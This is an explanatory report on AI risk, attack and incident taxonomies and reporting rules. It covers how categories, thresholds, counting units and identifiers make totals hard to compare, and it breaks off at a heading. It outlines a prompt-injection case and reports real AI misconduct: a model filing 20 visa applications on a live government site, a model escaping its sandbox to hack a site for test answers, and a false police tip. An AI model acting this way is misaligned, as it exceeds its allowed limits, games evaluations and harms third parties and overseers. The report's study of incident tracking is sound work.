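# Keeping AI Threat and Incident Taxonomies Comparable as They Split and Change

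## The taxonomies in use and why they diverge

An AI incident taxonomy is a published set of defined categories for sorting reports of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI). Related taxonomies sort the risks that AI might bring, or the ways to attack an AI system. Universities, companies, standards bodies and volunteer groups all publish these taxonomies, and none has become the standard. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) counts 74 frameworks containing 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk, which it sorts into 24 subject areas. The average framework covers 8 of these areas, the narrowest covers 1 and the broadest covers 20.

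The maintainers of these taxonomies revise them, add to them and copy from one another, sometimes within months. Totals under one taxonomy then stop being comparable with totals under another, or with last year's totals under the same one.

In an invented case, a company's email assistant, built on a language model, reads a message with instructions hidden in it, follows them and sends customer records to a stranger. The local newspaper reports a hack, the company files a data breach, and a security researcher writes up a prompt injection, the field's name for text that steers a model against its operator's wishes. Someone who searches for any one of those terms will find only one of the three reports. With a common category, that person can find all three, compare the case with a similar one at another firm, and count how often such cases occur. Shared words don't help much without shared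 definitions. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a taxonomy's design limits how far anyone can add up incident records across systems, jurisdictions and years.

### Risks, attack techniques and incidents

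Writers on AI safety often put risks, threats and incidents in one list. A risk is something that might happen. Slattery and colleagues, following the Society for Risk Analysis, define it as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. A threat, or more narrowly an attack technique, is something an adversary does. An incident is something that happened to somebody on a particular date. In the email case, the risk is a leak of private data, the technique is prompt injection, and the incident is the sending of those particular records.

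Risks, attack techniques and incidents do not match one to one. Many risks involve no attacker, such as the risk that a medical model works worse for one ethnic group. There are also many techniques that have not yet appeared in an incident. Since September 2025, ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has graded each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the grade "feasible" as meaning that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. For some risk categories, it is hard to say what an incident would look like. One is the welfare of AI systems, which 3% of the frameworks in Slattery and colleagues' review cover.

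The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, asks users to keep reported incidents apart from predicted risks and publishes them as separate datasets, but it sorts both by the same risk domains. This lets readers compare predicted risks with reported incidents, but nobody has settled whether categories made for predicted risks also fit incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch among their open problems. Slattery and colleagues have not formally studied whether independent users can sort new risks reliably with their taxonomies. That gap matters more once other people apply the same categories to incidents.

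### What the main schemes classify

MIT's AI risk repository contains two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by who or what causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy classifies them by the kind of hazard or harm. The repository's fourth version dates from December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). IBM's AI Risk Atlas, described in Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), *AI Risk Atlas*, groups risks by where they originate. AIR 2024, an academic list, takes its 314 risk types from regulations and company policies, according to Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*.

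Two schemes developed through work on incident records. The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, separates tangible from intangible harm. It also separates harm that occurred from harm that could reasonably have occurred (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*). The GMF (goals, methods and failures) scheme records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the bad result, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". The classification framework of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, describes the AI system along five dimensions, from its economic context to its task and output. On its own, it can show an analyst what kind of system failed but very little about the failure.

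The security taxonomies start from the attacker. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the adversary's goal at a given step. OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, publishes short ranked lists. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, from prompt injection (first) to improper output handling (tenth). A separate OWASP list for agents, meaning systems that take actions through tools, runs from agent goal hijack to rogue agents. NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion attacks (inputs altered to fool a model), poisoning attacks (corrupted training data) and privacy attacks against predictive AI, and adds misuse for generative AI. The latest final edition of its taxonomy is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev and Oprea, have drafted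 a successor with the same title, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) differs slightly from the others in that it collects evidence that a model or system can fail. Its *Taxonomy Library* gives auditors a view of these failures by effect and developers a view by stage of work.

| Scheme | Maintainer | What it classifies | Categories | Latest release |
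|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Causes of risks | 3 factors, 3 levels each | Version 4, December 2025 |
| MIT domain taxonomy | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Hazards and harms | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Version 4, December 2025 |
| AI Harm Framework | CSET | Harms in incidents | 2 top-level types, each actual or potential | 2023 |
| GMF | Pittaras and McGregor | Goals, technologies and technical failures in incidents | 3 facets | 2023 |
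| Framework for the Classification of AI Systems | OECD | AI systems in their context | 5 dimensions | 2022 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Adversary behaviour | 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques (November 2025) | Monthly in 2026 |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Security risks of language-model applications | 10 | August 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Security risks of agents | 10 | December 2025 |
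| Adversarial Machine Learning | NIST | Attacks and mitigations | 3 attack classes for predictive AI, 4 for generative AI | Final March 2025, draft November 2026 |
| AVID taxonomy | AVID | Failures of AI systems | 3 domains, 6 lifecycle stages | Undated web edition |
| AIR 2024 | Zeng and colleagues | Risks named in regulations and company policies | 314 | 2024 |
| AI Risk Atlas | IBM | Risks by origin | 5 origins | July 2025 |

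The ATLAS counts come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports the move to monthly releases. The numbers in the table are a poor measure of coverage. AIR 2024 is an inventory, while OWASP's lists are priorities, and a list of ten priorities has no "other" category for incidents that fit none of them. Someone who counts incidents using only OWASP's ten categories will leave those incidents out without noticing.

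### Why they diverge

Taxonomies diverge largely because they serve different purposes. For the leaking email assistant, a GMF annotator records the technical fault and a CSET annotator records the loss to the customers. Both records are correct, and neither replaces the other. Sidhu and colleagues therefore argue that using several taxonomies side by side may be useful, but that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because the definition determines legal duties. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, accordingly hosts several taxonomies. The argument is sound for schemes that record different things, but weaker for MIT's domains, IBM's atlas and AIR 2024, which are all lists of risks and overlap heavily.

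Galdon Clavell and colleagues object to this second kind of plurality. They say that regulators cannot readily compare audits from different providers and that practitioners keep reinventing definitions. The complaint is plausible, though it comes from Eticas, an auditing firm, in a paper that proposes its own taxonomy of 70 active subcategories as the remedy. IBM likewise started its atlas to address the lack of interoperability, and MIT started its repository to harmonise existing schemes. All three efforts produced mappings to other schemes, but each also added a new one.

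New technology is currently the most visible cause. ATLAS had 30 techniques in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021), 66 in September 2025 and 84 two months later. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents. OWASP's list for language models already had a category for excessive agency, where a system has more power to act than it should. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project still felt it had to go deeper into agents, so it made a second list. The new NIST draft has a separate index of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme that sorted incidents by technology before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and never changed would now put most incidents under "other". Schemes like GMF, which has a technology facet, are the most exposed to this problem.

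Taxonomies also diverge because of the laws they follow. The EU's AI Act requires harm before an event counts as a "serious incident", while California's SB 53 also covers some events that precede harm, so a scheme based on one law will collect different events from a scheme based on the other. Laws also change while people are classifying by them. Golpayegani and colleagues based a vocabulary of AI risks on the AI Act and had to work through seven versions of it between April 2021 and July 2024. Amendments followed in July 2026.

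Local needs explain much of the remaining divergence. China's TC260, a national standards committee, organises its framework by the source of a risk rather than the kind of harm. The AI Incident Database uses a customised, more detailed version of CSET's general framework. Vocabulary also differs. The NIST draft uses "SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal documents of autumn 2026 use for what others call AI. The attacks are the same under either name, but anyone who searches federal documents for "AI systems" will now miss some of them.

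### Releases, extensions and forks

A release is a new dated or numbered version of a taxonomy published by its own maintainer, such as MIT's Version 4 or OWASP's 2026 list. Because the same body controls both the old and new versions, it can record exactly what changed. But Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies describe an explicit revision process.

An extension adds local categories without changing the original ones. A hospital that needs finer detail might divide "compromise of privacy" into leaks of diagnoses and leaks of addresses. If each new category falls wholly within one original category, the hospital can still report a figure for the original category by adding up its local figures. Golpayegani and colleagues use the word "extension" for a scheme of 9 harm types and 69 subtypes that grew out of the taxonomy of AIAAIC, a media-based collection of AI incidents.

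A fork is a copy that someone else then changes independently. MIT's domain taxonomy is a fork of an earlier classification of language-model risks, which Slattery and colleagues tried on their data and changed until it covered everything they had collected. ATLAS has a partly similar origin, since 14 of its 16 tactics in 2021 came from version 9 of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATT&CK has changed since then, with a further release listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). MITRE maintains both ATLAS and ATT&CK and can reconcile them, but when different organisations maintain the copies, there may be nobody responsible for tracking how they relate.

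A copy of a taxonomy can also become inaccurate without anyone editing it, because the original changes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still describes MIT's domain taxonomy as having 23 categories, but MIT now lists 24.

### Three tests of interoperability

Maintainers tend to call two schemes interoperable once a table links their categories, which is a weak sense of the word. Someone using two schemes, or two releases of one scheme, might want to do three separate things: translate a record from one to the other, add their totals, or continue a trend across both.

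An analyst can translate records from scheme A to scheme B without rereading the reports if a record's category under A always determines its category under B. Often this works in only one direction. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat "leakage of personal information" as an exact match for both MIT's subdomain 2.1 and IBM's "revealing personal information in output". But MIT's definition also covers private facts that a model infers and the loss of confidential intellectual property. An analyst can therefore recode a record from IBM's heading as 2.1, but cannot tell from the label 2.1 alone whether IBM's heading applies.

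Even within one scheme, a category's number may not be enough to identify it. Slattery and colleagues' paper uses 4.2 for cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 for fraud, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has them the other way round.

Adding totals also requires that both sources count the same unit under the same inclusion rule, and that no event is counted twice. For two collections X and Y, the combined number is |X| + |Y| − |X ∩ Y|, and the last term is unknown until someone matches the records. AIAAIC's repository holds more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage, and the AI Incident Database also draws on press reports, so the overlap is unlikely to be small. MIT's domains are also not mutually exclusive. The email case could fall under both 2.1 (privacy) and 2.2 (security attacks), and a sum over subdomains would then count it twice.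 Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any single taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database, so a category total there partly depends on how many incidents annotators have coded.

A trend stays comparable over time if a change in the count reflects a change in the world and not in the categories. An analyst who charted the number of different ATLAS techniques in incident reports would probably see a rise in late 2025 whatever attackers were doing, because the catalogue had just gained 18 techniques. ReversingLabs reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 ranking to third in 2026. This may reflect growing danger, but it may also reflect a change in method. The 2026 edition was the first to weigh expert opinion against a large body of incident data, according to a sponsor whom OWASP (2026) quotes. The ranks alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

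A scheme can pass one of these tests and fail another. A database that never changed its private categories would have excellent trend data, but nobody else could translate its records. Frequent revision keeps a scheme current with the technology and aligned with other schemes, but makes its new records harder to compare with its old ones. Sidhu and colleagues list this among their open problems for AI. Medicine, software security and biology have dealt with versions of it for much longer.

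### Three older systems

Health ministries and statistical offices use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to code causes of death. Hospitals use it to code diagnoses, and insurers in some countries use its codes to pay claims. It grew out of a list of causes of death by the French statistician Jacques Bertillon, which the International Statistical Institute approved in 1893. The World Health Organization has maintained the classification since the sixth revision, in 1948. The eleventh revision took effect in January 2022, though many countries still use the tenth. Of the three systems, the ICD is the one people use to calculate totals and long-term trends.

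The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw in software and hardware, such as a program's failure to check input before acting on it. MITRE published the first drafts in 2006 and version 1.0 in 2008. Makers of security tools label their tools' findings with CWE identifiers, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database assigns them to vulnerabilities in particular products. Because CWE classifies flaws rather than attacks or events, it most resembles AVID's taxonomy among the AI schemes.

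Biological nomenclature is the oldest. Botanists date their names from Linnaeus's *Species Plantarum* of 1753, and zoologists date theirs from the tenth edition of his *Systema Naturae*, of 1758. Separate international codes now govern the names of animals, bacteria, and plants together with algae and fungi. Researchers, museums, conservation agencies and customs officers depend on these codes to know which organism a document refers to. The codes regulate names but leave the grouping of organisms to biologists, so two botanists can disagree about whether two populations form one species while following the same naming rules.

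## What counts as an incident under different reporting rules

Two organisations can apply the same categories with equal care and still publish different totals, because each starts from different events. An organisation counts only events that somebody noticed and passed on to it, and that qualify under its reporting rule. Its total also depends on what it counts as one incident. The wording of the rule determines which events qualify and, if the drafters were careful, what counts as one incident. The rule also affects which events are noticed and passed on, since companies look harder for things they must report.

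A 2026 case shows how much depends on a reporting rule's wording. Anthropic was testing an AI model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) dates 19 of them to August and one to May. The department processed none of them, and an official said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic found the episode in late September and told the department on 8 October.

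### The rules side by side

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If the same harm "could plausibly" follow but has not, the OECD calls the event a hazard. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) bases its reporting form on the incident definition.

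Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the member state where it happened. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so when providers must start reporting depends on the timetable in the July 2026 amendments. The Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues were still working from draft templates in July 2026.

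California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside any test designed to provoke such deception.

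New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws.

The newest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the federal term for AI) as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. It defines a control near miss separately.

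| Rule | Events it admits | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition and framework | Actual harm of any severity; plausible harm counts as a hazard | Anyone, voluntarily | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
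| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Anyone, voluntarily | None |
| AIAAIC | Events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | Anyone, voluntarily | None |
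| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Significant uninstructed actions by agents; near misses separately | Organisations that train, test or deploy agents, voluntarily | None that binds |

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as covering any rogue behaviour by the companies' products. The force's statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, does not define an incident or set a penalty for failing to report one. The force has since put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a reporting process.

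### Realised and potential harm

The OECD and the EU count an event as an incident only if it caused harm, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also count events that might have caused harm. California falls between them because it requires harm in three of its four clauses but not in the one on deception.

Definitions of potential harm also differ. Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database, wrote of systems that "very nearly" caused harm. The OECD requires only that harm could plausibly follow, which covers far more cases. If an evaluator finds that a hospital's triage model misreads one kind of scan, that is a hazard under the OECD's definition even if the hospital has never given the model such a scan, but it would be a stretch to say that the model very nearly caused harm.

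The federal near miss differs more deeply because it is a near loss of control, which need not endanger people or property. If a firewall had stopped Anthropic's model from reaching the State Department's site, NIST, NSA and CISA would call that a near miss, provided the risk of a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The model did reach the site, which is a completed control incident under the federal definition but at most a hazard under the OECD's. An analyst who equated federal near misses with OECD hazards would therefore count the blocked attempt but miss the one that reached the site.

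### Severity

Suppose a shopping assistant orders the wrong item and a customer loses $50. That is harm to property, so the OECD would call it an incident, and the AI Incident Database could record it. It is not a serious incident under EU rules, and it is far less severe than the incidents on California's list.

The EU's definition is similar to the OECD's but stricter about the severity of some harms. It requires death or serious harm to health where the OECD's requires only injury, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. Neither definition sets a severity threshold for breaches of fundamental-rights law. Almost every serious incident under the EU's definition is therefore also an incident under the OECD's, so an analyst could filter a collection made under the OECD's definition to find the EU's serious incidents, if each record gave enough detail on severity.

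California's SB 53 set a higher bar. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment for a test, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test (Willison, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called that a mistake. An earlier version of New York's act required death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage, a threshold that any court could apply but almost no event would reach.

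Under the federal guidance, an action must be "significant" to count as a control incident, but the agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two laboratories could therefore read identical logs and, in good faith, report different numbers of incidents.

### Source and target

A cybersecurity incident targets an information system, while a control incident, according to a footnote by NIST, NSA and CISA, originates in the AI system. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to.

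The agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker steers an agent with a prompt injection, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The hypothetical case of the email assistant that sent customer records to a stranger therefore falls outside the definition. It is still a cybersecurity incident, because the records lost their confidentiality, and probably an OECD incident, because privacy is a legally protected right. By contrast, the visa case looks very much like a control incident, but nobody attacked or breached anything.

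The visa case could count as a cybersecurity incident under the standing federal definition, although Hoefer notes that it was not a conventional intrusion. The definition, which the agencies quote in the same footnote, also covers violations of law and of acceptable-use policies. Filing false applications on a government site could meet that part of the definition, even though the site worked normally.

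California's list includes incidents in which the model is the target (stolen weights) and incidents in which it is the source of the threat (loss of control and deception). Unless the state published the four kinds of incident separately, its yearly total would combine thefts with losses of control, which have different causes and remedies.

### The counting unit

Suppose a customer-service assistant installed by 50 firms has one fault that gives 3,000 people a wrong refund. This is 1 incident if analysts count faults, 50 if they count deployments and 3,000 if they count people. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of what to count as an open problem, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The definitions do little to settle these questions. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows an analyst to merge the 3,000 refunds into one incident but gives no rule for where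 the series ends. The federal definition covers an "occurrence" involving one or more agents, which helps with a swarm of agents acting together but not with the same agent acting again a month later.

When Anthropic checked its own tests in July 2026, after the OpenAI hack, it had to decide what to count as one incident. In 141,006 evaluation runs, it found six in which its models had reached real outside systems. It reported these as three incidents because four of the runs had affected the same organisation, according to a company explanation quoted by Willison. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the number as four, because the first search had missed some transcripts. All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, so someone counting causes could defend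 a total of one.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The visa applications came to light in late September. Anthropic considers them significantly less severe than the four incidents, so they would not have changed the total even if the search had found them. The total of four is therefore the number of incidents above a severity threshold that Anthropic set, in transcripts it could search, grouped by a rule it chose. Those choices are reasonable, but another company could make different, equally reasonable ones, and the two totals would not be comparable.

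The visa case has the same problem. It involved 20 applications on one website, in two separate months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups behaviour into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. So the case could add 20, 2 or 1 to a total, or be grouped with similar cases and not counted separately.

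### The visa applications under each rule

The incomplete forms are not an incident under the OECD definition. Nobody was hurt, no infrastructure stopped working, and the forms, which the department never processed, did no evident damage to property or rights. They could count as a hazard if a similar episode might plausibly lead to harm, for example by overloading a visa office or putting a real person's name on a false application. That is a judgement, and the text has no test for "plausibly". Anyone could file the report at any time.

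Article 73 does not cover them. None of the listed harms occurred, and the event took place on a US website during a test, while the duty applies to high-risk systems on the EU market and incidents in member states. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, but that duty depends on the same kinds of harm.

Anthropic probably owed no report under California's list. Nobody stole weights, and no catastrophe followed. One could argue that Anthropic lost control of the model, but that clause requires death or bodily injury. The clause on deception is the nearest fit, since a model that files false applications could be said to deceive. However, it covers deception of the developer, and here the State Department received the false information. The behaviour would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and Anthropic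 describes the real-world impact as minimal. If a report had been required, it would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, and telling the State Department would not have met the duty. New York's law uses the same words, so the result there would be the same, although that law was not yet in force.

Whether the case enters the AI Incident Database depends on the editors. Anyone may submit it, and the submitter doesn't have to prove harm because the definition includes "alleged" harm. But the editors would have to decide whether 20 unprocessed forms nearly harmed people, property or the environment. AIAAIC's definition requires a public event that takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". However serious the case was, it could not qualify until Anthropic and the department spoke about it in October. Even then, "disruption" is a strong word for what happened. AIAAIC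 also collects controversies, and the case would easily fit that category.

The federal guidance fits best. Hoefer concludes that the episode looks a lot like a control incident. The model was an agent, nobody told it to use the live site, and the practice form marked the limits of the task. Nobody outside was harmed, but control incidents "may or may not affect an external party". It is unclear whether the episode was "significant". Someone might object that the operator did tell the model to submit a form, though not that one, but the definition also covers implicit limits. The developer would be responsible for notifying the government. The guidance is voluntary and appeared after the event, so Anthropic did not violate it by waiting.

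The White House demanded immediate disclosure after the disclosure had already been made. The demand does apply to whatever Anthropic or any other company finds next, and a company that wants to be safe will have to guess how small an incident can be and still count.

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a notice on 8 October would have been on time if Anthropic had found the applications on 23 September or later. If the deadline were 72 hours from discovery, a discovery in September would have made the notice late. Neither deadline limits how long an event may go unnoticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not find it until late September, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months.

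The choice of date also affects quarterly statistics. The first visa application was made in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic found it in the third, and the department heard of it in the fourth. Two collections that agree on everything else will show different trends if one counts events by the date they happened and the other by the date they were reported.

### What shared report fields can repair

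The OECD addresses these differences with a common reporting form. To build it, Perset and colleagues took 88 candidate criteria from the AI Incident Database and three OECD sources: its classification of AI systems, its portal of product recalls and its media-based AI Incidents Monitor. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 to cover gaps, for a total of 29. The OECD designed the form to complement national rules, so a country can keep its own threshold and still collect the same facts as other countries.

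Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Severity runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. The severity field alone would make collections much easier to compare, because an analyst could drop the hazards from a collection that includes them before comparing it with one that doesn't.

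The mandatory fields are less helpful for finding duplicates. The date of first occurrence, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are all optional, yet people would use them to tell whether two records describe the same event. The visa case would be hard to match without them. Anthropic's report leaves out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, while the State Department's account gives the number and type of applications. If one database relied on Anthropic's report and another on the State Department's account, they could easily enter the same event twice. The OECD expects some users to make more fields mandatory, and the four above are the obvious candidates.

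The OECD form's 29 criteria omit some information the comparison needs. They include the date of first known occurrence but not the date of discovery, and the number of people affected but not the number of times the failure recurred. The European Commission's template for general-purpose models has fields for start, end and detection dates, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define them, so an "end date" could be the day of the fix or the day the harm stopped. The CSET proposal for mandatory reporting includes frequency among its measures of impact. The OECD form also has no field for whether anybody instructed the system to act as it did. A reporter can select "intentional misuse" to describe how the system relates to the incident, but selecting "direct cause" leaves open whether there was an attacker. If the form also recorded discovery date, recurrence and instruction,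 an analyst could apply most of the rules above to any record.

No set of fields can recover an event that nobody reported. A broad collection can be filtered to fit a narrow definition, but a regulator who receives only serious incidents cannot work out from them how many lesser ones there were. Statistical corrections for a rule change have the same limit, because they need some events that people have judged under both rules. Unreported events are also unlikely to be a random sample. Companies detect what their monitors look for, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The AI Incident Database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so an energetic volunteer can raise its total. Fields also don't standardise judgement words such as "significant" and "plausibly", which will mean different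 things to different reporters whether they write a paragraph or tick a box.

### One threshold or several

Reporting thresholds can reasonably differ depending on what the recipient will do with the reports. A wider duty to report makes more work for the people who write reports and the people who read them, particularly where officials review reports by hand. If every mistaken $50 order went to the authority that must react within days to a failing power grid, the authority would notice the grid failure later.

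Legal certainty is another reason to define incidents more narrowly in mandatory reporting rules. A company that faces a fine for failing to report needs to know in advance what it must report, and "death or bodily injury" is a much clearer test than "could plausibly lead to" harm. A research database imposes no fines, so it can use the vaguer wording and collect more events. Hoefer observes that a frank report of what failed and when the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A legal duty to report every near miss might therefore discourage candour and produce many short, lawyerly reports from which nobody learns much.

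Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting now, since doing it after each has built its own system would be costly and inefficient. Kevin Paeth and co-authors, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, argue for reporting all incidents because some harms, which high reporting thresholds would miss, look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. The OpenAI hack is also an argument for common, lower thresholds, because it was a clear warning that happened to injure nobody.

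The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about who must report what and by when, and the second is mostly about what the terms mean. Regulators could agree on one graded scale and each set its own threshold for mandatory reporting. Totals above the highest threshold would then be comparable everywhere. The OECD's five grades already come close to such a scale, but they do not cover California's clause on deception or the federal control incident, which both concern how far a system escaped its operator's control rather than how much damage it did. Those would need a second scale, and the severity scores that the federal agencies have deferred are the natural place to start one.

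New York copied California's definition of an incident but not its reporting deadline, which shows that legislatures can share a definition while setting other rules themselves. The shared definition also gives California's interpretation more weight, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its law to matter across the United States and abroad. If the two states come to interpret "loss of control" or "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently, their incident totals will diverge even though the legal text is identical.

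## Identifiers and version numbers

A maintainer can change a taxonomy's text while the codes on old records stay the same. Whether anyone can still use those records depends on how the maintainer builds identifiers and numbers releases.

### What must stay fixed

In September 2025, MITRE renamed an attack technique in ATLAS from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to *AI Agent Tool Invocation* but kept its identifier, AML.T0053. MITRE now defines the technique as an adversary using access to an AI agent to call the tools that the agent can reach. A company that stored AML.T0053 in its incident log can still find the technique in the current catalogue, where the old name no longer appears.

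A maintainer can safely change a category's name, wording, examples, rank and place in the hierarchy, as long as the identifier still stands for the same set of possible events. Giving a retired identifier to a new category is never safe, even years later. In October 2026, MITRE brought back a mobile technique that ATT&CK had last included in version 11, in 2022. If MITRE had reused the technique's identifier in the meantime, the identifier would now have two meanings.

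To decide whether new wording changes a definition's meaning, let A be the set of events that fit the old definition and B the set of events that fit the new one.

- If A = B, the category can keep its identifier.
- If B contains A and more, the old records are still correct, but the count will rise even if nothing in the world has changed.
- If A contains B and more, some old records are now wrong.

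The category needs a new identifier in the last two cases, and also when it gains some events and loses others. A category that moves to a new parent passes the test, but its old and new parents may not. The World Health Organization (WHO) moved stroke from diseases of the circulatory system in ICD-10 to diseases of the nervous system in ICD-11. Even if "stroke" covered the same patients in both versions, "diseases of the circulatory system" would have lost one of its largest causes of death.

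To decide whether a reworded category needs a new identifier, a maintainer can take a sample of existing records that careful coders classified the same way and check whether any would now go in a different category. If none would, the maintainer can keep the identifier and record the rewording in a version number. A stricter test that allowed no event to move would be unworkable, because almost any clarification moves a few borderline events.

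Eticas followed the rule when it broadened its category for leaks of personally identifiable information (PII). Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy replaced the identifier "pii-leakage" with "sensitive-information-leakage" and that the old web address redirects to the new one. Someone who follows the link in an old audit therefore lands on a broader concept than the one the auditors tested. Eticas deals with this by tying each audit to a taxonomy version, so its published test of GPT-4 for PII leakage belongs to version 2.0.0.

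A borderline case is ATLAS's first technique, AML.T0000. An older copy of the catalogue at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes adversaries who search publicly available research to learn how a victim uses machine learning. The July 2026 text adds "and technical documentation" to the research they search. An attacker who read only a product manual probably fits the new wording and not the old, but the identifier is the same.

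ATT&CK's tactic TA0005 clearly fails the test. It was called "Defense Evasion" and covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them. In April 2026, MITRE split it into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth took over the code TA0005 and Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. A March record with the code TA0005 may therefore describe an attacker who switched off the logs, while a May record with that code should not. Reusing the code may have saved toolmakers some work, but a chart of TA0005 over time now has an unlabeled break in April.

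The change also affects other schemes. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file for July, still has a tactic called "Defense Evasion" and links it to ATT&CK's TA0005. The link may be right, since ATLAS defines the tactic as avoiding detection, which is close to Stealth, or it may be left over from before the split. A reader cannot tell which from the file.

### Rank as the identifier

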